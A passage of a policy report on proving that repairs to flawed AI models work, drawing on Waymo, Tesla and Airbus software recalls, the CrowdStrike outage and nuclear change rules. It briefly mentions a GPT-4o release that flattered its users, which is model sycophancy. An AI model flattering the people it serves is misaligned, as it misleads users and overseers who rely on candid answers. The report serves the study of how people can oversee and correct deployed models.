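| Every route has the repair | The provider and each reseller | A version and completion date for each platform, with a comparison or change test on each |
| The failure rate has fallen | An outside tester or a pool of deployers | No failures in 30,000 trials, planned in advance with every run reported; another 30,000 for medicine orders |
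| The repair covers unseen cases | An outside tester | Reworded requests that the provider has not seen, as part of those trials |
| The repair has not caused serious new faults | The provider | Regression results, with the smallest drop the tests could detect |
| The repair works in the product | Each deployer with a dangerous use | Its own regression test, then 30 days of comparing the model's reports with the pharmacy's records |

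Someone other than the provider should then record the decision and the reasons for it, as an NRC project manager does. The record should also state what result would reopen the issue. One false medicine report in live use might be enough to reopen it.

The old version must fail the test, because otherwise 30,000 clean trials could mean only that the test never triggers the flaw. This requirement would have kept one of the Claude faults open, since Anthropic's engineers never reproduced the token-selection problem on Sonnet 4. They could have recorded that change as a precaution, but not as a verified repair.

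A restaurant could reasonably rely on the shared evidence and a few tests of its own. A clinic would have to do the work in the last row, and if it handles fewer than 1,000 orders a day, it would need more than 30 days to learn as much. The decision should also name the routes it covers, because an issue can be closed for the provider's API but still open for a reseller that has not finished updating, and it may never close for downloaded copies.

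## What instant updates change: evidence from cars, aircraft and AI services

A provider can replace a hosted model within hours, while the NRC allows 5 to 10 years for plants to make a change and inspectors to check it. Carmakers and airlines already repair whole fleets with software. Their regulators, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees US car recalls, publish files on what happened afterwards. In those files, installing the software usually takes less time than the other steps.

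### How far new weights travel

When a provider replaces the weights on its servers, only deployers that request the model by a general name, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, get the new version with their next request. A deployer that requests a dated snapshot keeps the old weights, and the flaw, until it switches or the provider retires the snapshot. A derivative model stays the same until its maker repeats the extra training on the repaired weights, and a downloaded copy stays the same until its holder replaces it.

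A provider's retirement policy limits how long a flawed snapshot can stay on its servers. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI announced about three months ahead that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest from its API. Google has promised developers two weeks' warning by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names. Microsoft's Azure service has let customers choose whether a deployment upgrades when a new default version appears, upgrades only when the old version expires, or never upgrades and stops working on the retirement date.

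A long notice period protects deployers from sudden changes but also leaves the flaw in place longer. In the running example, suppose 4,000 of the 6,000 API deployments use the general name and the other 2,000 use a snapshot. Suppose also that the cloud resellers need two weeks to install the new version and that the repair works perfectly.

| Deployments | When they get the repair | False reports in the first 60 days |
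| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 using the general name | At once | 0 |
| 3,000 through cloud resellers | After 14 days | 4,200 |
| 2,000 on a snapshot | After 60 days, when the provider retires it | 12,000 |
| 1,000 running downloaded weights | Never | 6,000 |

The total is 22,200, compared with 60,000 if the provider had done nothing. The downloaded copies still produce 100 false reports a day. The 2,000 is a guess, because providers publish little about how their traffic divides between versions.

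### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns every car in its fleet, which makes the fleet unusually simple to repair. In September 2025 its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, so it sometimes classified its own car as an obstruction when it was waiting behind or beside a bus, and the car drove on.

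The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release, and it installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Every car had the fix by the time Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

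The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children get on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so. The district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025) that Waymo had refused, and by 1 December the district had recorded the company's 20th violation of the school year. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) puts the total at 24 by mid-January.

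Some of the early cases are ambiguous. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) mentions five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. But the rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the fix yet. Anyone judging a staged repair needs the installation date for each vehicle.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy works. Installation of the remedy had taken 12 days and finished on 17 November 2025, 354 days before the query opened. Most of the violations NHTSA knew of had occurred after installation finished. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles were under review and that Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. NHTSA's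 file listed the query as open.

The repair may have reduced violations even though most of them came after it, because the period afterwards was much longer than the roughly nine weeks the cars had driven with the flaw, even allowing for school holidays. The update probably removed one of several causes of the cars passing buses. In its filing, Waymo attributes only 12 citations to the priority-vehicle feature, fewer than the Austin district alone had counted.

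NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigation board, describes a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked an assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so performing better than humans, as Waymo claims to, is a fairly low standard in this case.

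Even with a single cause, proving that the repair worked would have taken months. Waymo linked 12 citations to the flaw in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November, or about one every four days. At that rate, it would have needed about 13 days without a citation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 128 days to show a tenfold fall. Counted from 17 November, the 128 days would have ended in late March. The fleet covered about 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), but only encounters with stopped school buses test this repair.

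### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla can also send software to its cars, but owners have to install it. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent such misuse. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records the software's installation.

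| Quarter | Cars counted as remedied | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| April to June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| July to September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| October to December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| October to December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

One car in ten still lacked the free wireless update at the first report, and 23,728 cars still lacked it two years after the recall. These figures are the closest available guide to how long deployers might stay on an old model. They may well understate that time, because a car owner has little reason to refuse an update, while a deployer may have built a product around the old version's behavior.

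The count of remedied cars also overstates how much of the remedy was in use. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five parts of the update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. It also suspended drivers for a week for repeatedly ignoring warnings. The fifth part was an optional setting that made the whole system switch off if the driver accidentally overrode the steering. On cars already on the road, this setting was off by default and drivers could change it even while moving, but a car counted as remedied whether the setting was on or off.

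NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* explains that the agency closed its investigation of the defect in April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars. That month, NHTSA also opened a separate investigation into whether the recall had worked. Using two investigations avoids the weakness in the NRC's old use of "resolved".

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened the new inquiry 135 days after the recall, cites 20 crashes of cars that had the remedy. Nine were collisions with something in the car's path, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override. NHTSA's laboratory also tested the old and updated software with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began.

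To tell from twenty crashes whether the remedy had failed, the agency needed to know how far the cars had driven. It therefore asked Tesla for the date each car received the remedy, weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without it, and weekly numbers of warnings. With those figures, the agency could compare crash rates, although owners who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who don't.

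Tesla had complicated that comparison by sending more updates. It had changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring and released separate fixes for skidding and for collisions in turning lanes, both related to problems NHTSA had raised earlier. If crashes fell, the agency would have to work out which update caused the drop. An AI provider that patches its model every week would create the same difficulty for anyone trying to evaluate a repair.

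NHTSA sometimes accepts a software repair without a recall. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" lets owners move a parked car with a phone, and cars using it had hit garage doors and parked cars. NHTSA investigated the feature from 6 January 2025 to 3 April 2026, according to its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, the agency closed the investigation after several updates because the incidents were rare and minor, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

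### The Airbus A320 directive

On 30 October 2025, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly lost height, injuring several passengers. Airbus said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need (Dawn, *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident*, 2025). The suspected part was a computer called the ELAC, which helps control pitch and roll. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), a software update had introduced the weakness.

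EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency directives on 28 November. Airlines had to replace or modify the computers on affected aircraft before the next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About two thirds of the jets were repaired by restoring the previous software. This took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Three days after the announcement, fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed the repair, Airbus said in CNews' *Logiciel Airbus vulnérable aux radiations solaires* (2025).

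The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the repair. The agency allowed three hours of work for each repair, at $85 an hour. Labour for those 550 aircraft would cost $140,250, less than half what the NRC once assumed a nuclear plant lost in electricity sales in a day.

Installation is easy to prove. Each version of the computer has its own part number, which an inspector can compare with the directive. Under US maintenance rules, whoever does the work signs a record of it, and the operator must keep a record of how each aircraft complies with each directive. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply.

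There is much less evidence that the repair prevents the fault. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. An event this rare could easily not recur for months, even without a repair. Confidence in the old software presumably rests on its earlier record in service, which is why a rollback to a well-used version needs less new evidence than a new patch.

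| | Installing the repair | Establishing that it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 12 days | NHTSA opened an inquiry 354 days after installation ended |
| Tesla | 90% of cars by the first quarterly report, 99% after two years | NHTSA opened an inquiry 135 days after the recall |
| Airbus | Hours per aircraft, about three days for nearly all the fleet | Mostly trust in the earlier version; the account of the cause was still preliminary in July 2026 |

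### One update, one new defect everywhere

Updates had introduced two of these three defects, Waymo's and Airbus's, so an update can spread a new defect across a fleet as quickly as it can deliver a repair.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file crashed the computers by making Falcon look for a 21st input when it had only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many machines crashed again before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 97 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online six days later.

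CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to run an older version of the program, but that choice didn't cover files like this one, which went to everybody at once. Model snapshots are limited in the same way, because they don't keep the serving software from changing.

A bad model update would rarely stop the provider's servers from accepting another update, so rolling it back should be easier than it was for CrowdStrike. But the rollback would not recover the medicine orders the model had already missed.

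### Evidence that disappears with the old version

NHTSA's laboratory could compare Tesla's old and new warnings because it could test both. An investigator can make the same comparison for a hosted model only if the provider has kept the old version. The weights alone may not be enough, since the failure can also depend on the provider's surrounding system, the type of chip and the randomness settings. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Those weights would help with a flaw like flattery, but wouldn't be enough to reproduce the serving faults of August and September 2025.

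Deployers lose evidence too, because their tests apply only to the version they tested. If the model is updated monthly, a clinic that spends 30 days comparing the model's reports with its pharmacy's records finishes just as the next update makes the results out of date. If updates are weekly and the clinic handles 1,000 orders a day, it collects 7,000 trials per version. Even if it found no failures, it could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 2,300. The original flaw occurred once in 10,000 requests, so the clinic could never confirm the repair from its own records.

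### The price of a staged release

After a faulty file caused the July 2024 failure, CrowdStrike said it would send such files to small groups of machines first and give customers more control over when they received them. A staged release has little downside for an ordinary update, but when the update is a repair, it leaves most users with the old flaw for longer.

Suppose that the provider's repair for false reports might contain a new flaw affecting one request in 1,000, and that it would take three days to notice. If the repair goes to everyone, a bad version causes 30,000 failures before the provider withdraws it. If it goes to 1 per cent of traffic, it causes 300, but the remaining traffic produces 2,970 of the old false reports in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the repair has the new flaw. If both kinds of failure are equally harmful, the two choices break even when:

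30,000p = 2,970 + 300p, which gives p = 0.1

So a three-day stage is worthwhile only if the chance of such a flaw is above 10 per cent. The threshold is much lower for a flaw that breaks every request and takes an hour to notice. A one-hour stage at 1 per cent allows about 41 more of the old false reports but could prevent more than 400,000 failures, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A provider should therefore almost always run a short stage, even for an urgent repair, but should have a specific reason for running a longer one.

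Staged releases also need someone looking for the right failure, which OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o lacked. Waymo's August release took weeks to reach most of its cars, and the first known school bus case came after that. It also matters which group gets the update first. Starting with restaurants protects the clinics' patients, but a flaw that appears only in medicine orders won't show up until the last stage.

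To roll back a model, a provider needs a good earlier version and a way to retire the bad one. EASA's directives required airlines to install a good earlier version and prohibited them from putting the faulty one back on repaired aircraft. The July 2026 directive also accepted later versions. An AI provider could likewise stop selling a flawed snapshot but keep it available to investigators.

Advance notice gives deployers time to run their regression tests, but an urgent repair can't wait 60 days. The alternative is to stop the dangerous use until the repair is ready. Waymo would not do this for the school bus problem, but it did when its cars could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA (2026) records that the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, began updating the cars on 16 June 2026, and started to resume freeway trips on 25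 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists the remedy as still under development, which shows that the restriction came before the repair. Similarly, when Waymo reported that its cars might not stop for flooded lanes, all of them already had an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A clinic's interim remedy could be having a staff member check every order with the pharmacy.

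### Which changes need permission first

Nuclear plants change all the time, and the NRC doesn't approve each change. Section 50.59 of its regulations, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a licensee alter the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment under two conditions. The change must leave the technical specifications, the operating limits in the licence, as they are. It must also stay within eight limits, which refer to the plant's safety analysis report, a document that describes the plant and works through the accidents it must withstand. The licensee needs approval first if the change would:

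- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction already analysed (four of the eight limits);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result (two);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation on which the safety analysis relies.

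The licensee must write down why its change qualifies and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years.

This system depends heavily on the licensee's judgement. Southern California Edison relied largely on section 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked less than a year after the unit restarted with the new equipment, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

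A similar rule would be difficult to apply to changes in a model's weights. An engineer who replaces a pump can trace its pipes and cables on a drawing and show which safety functions it affects. Further training can alter the weights behind every answer, so the provider can't show from documents alone that the model still handles medicine orders as it did before. The provider has to test the model on those orders, and ruling out a "minimal" increase in a rare failure takes a very large test. A general-purpose model also has no counterpart to the safety analysis report, which lists the accidents that a change is judged against.

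The rule would probably have allowed the flattering GPT-4o, Waymo's August release and Anthropic's removal of its workaround. All three companies had reason to think their changes were safe and would have confirmed this on a form. A written evaluation would still have helped investigators afterwards by showing which risks the company had considered.

The rule has a better chance if it applies to a particular use. A clinic could write its own short safety analysis, stating what it relies on the model for, which tests it runs and how many failures it can accept. The provider would announce every change to the weights or serving software, publish its test results and keep the old version available. If the update passed the clinic's tests, the clinic could adopt it without outside approval. The clinic would need approval if the failure rate rose above the limit or the product began doing something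 new, such as changing doses. This resembles the nuclear arrangement, in which the company that knows the plant evaluates the change. Here, though, the provider and the clinic would share the work, because the provider knows the model and the clinic knows how it is used.

Emergencies need an exception. Another NRC rule, section 50.54(x), allows a licensee to depart from its licence conditions when it must act immediately to protect the public and those conditions permit no adequate alternative. Similarly, an AI provider could be allowed to withdraw a model or restore an earlier version at any time, provided it explained the decision afterwards.

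### Where the fleets differ from general-purpose models

Regulators can find the owners of cars and aircraft. Waymo owned all 3,067 of its recalled vehicles, Tesla had a serial number for every car, and the FAA could count the aircraft on its register. No comparable list exists for a model's deployers, and some models, unlike cars and aircraft, can be downloaded and copied.

The tasks are also much narrower than a general-purpose model's. Traffic law defines what a driver must do at a stopped school bus, and Austin's buses have cameras that film violations. Waymo could also test its software around real buses with the school district in December 2025. It still took months to learn that the first repair was not enough. A general-purpose model can fail in thousands of uses, most of which have no agreed definition of a violation and no equivalent of the bus cameras to record one.

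One advantage of models is that testers can repeat the same situation exactly. A provider can send each live request to both the old and new versions, show the customer only one answer, and compare the two. For refunds, the version whose answer is hidden would have to use a copy of the payment system so that no customer gets paid twice. Waymo can replay recorded journeys in a simulator, but it has to guess how the other drivers would have reacted. A model provider has the same difficulty after the first reply in a conversation, because the customer responded to the version whose answer they saw.
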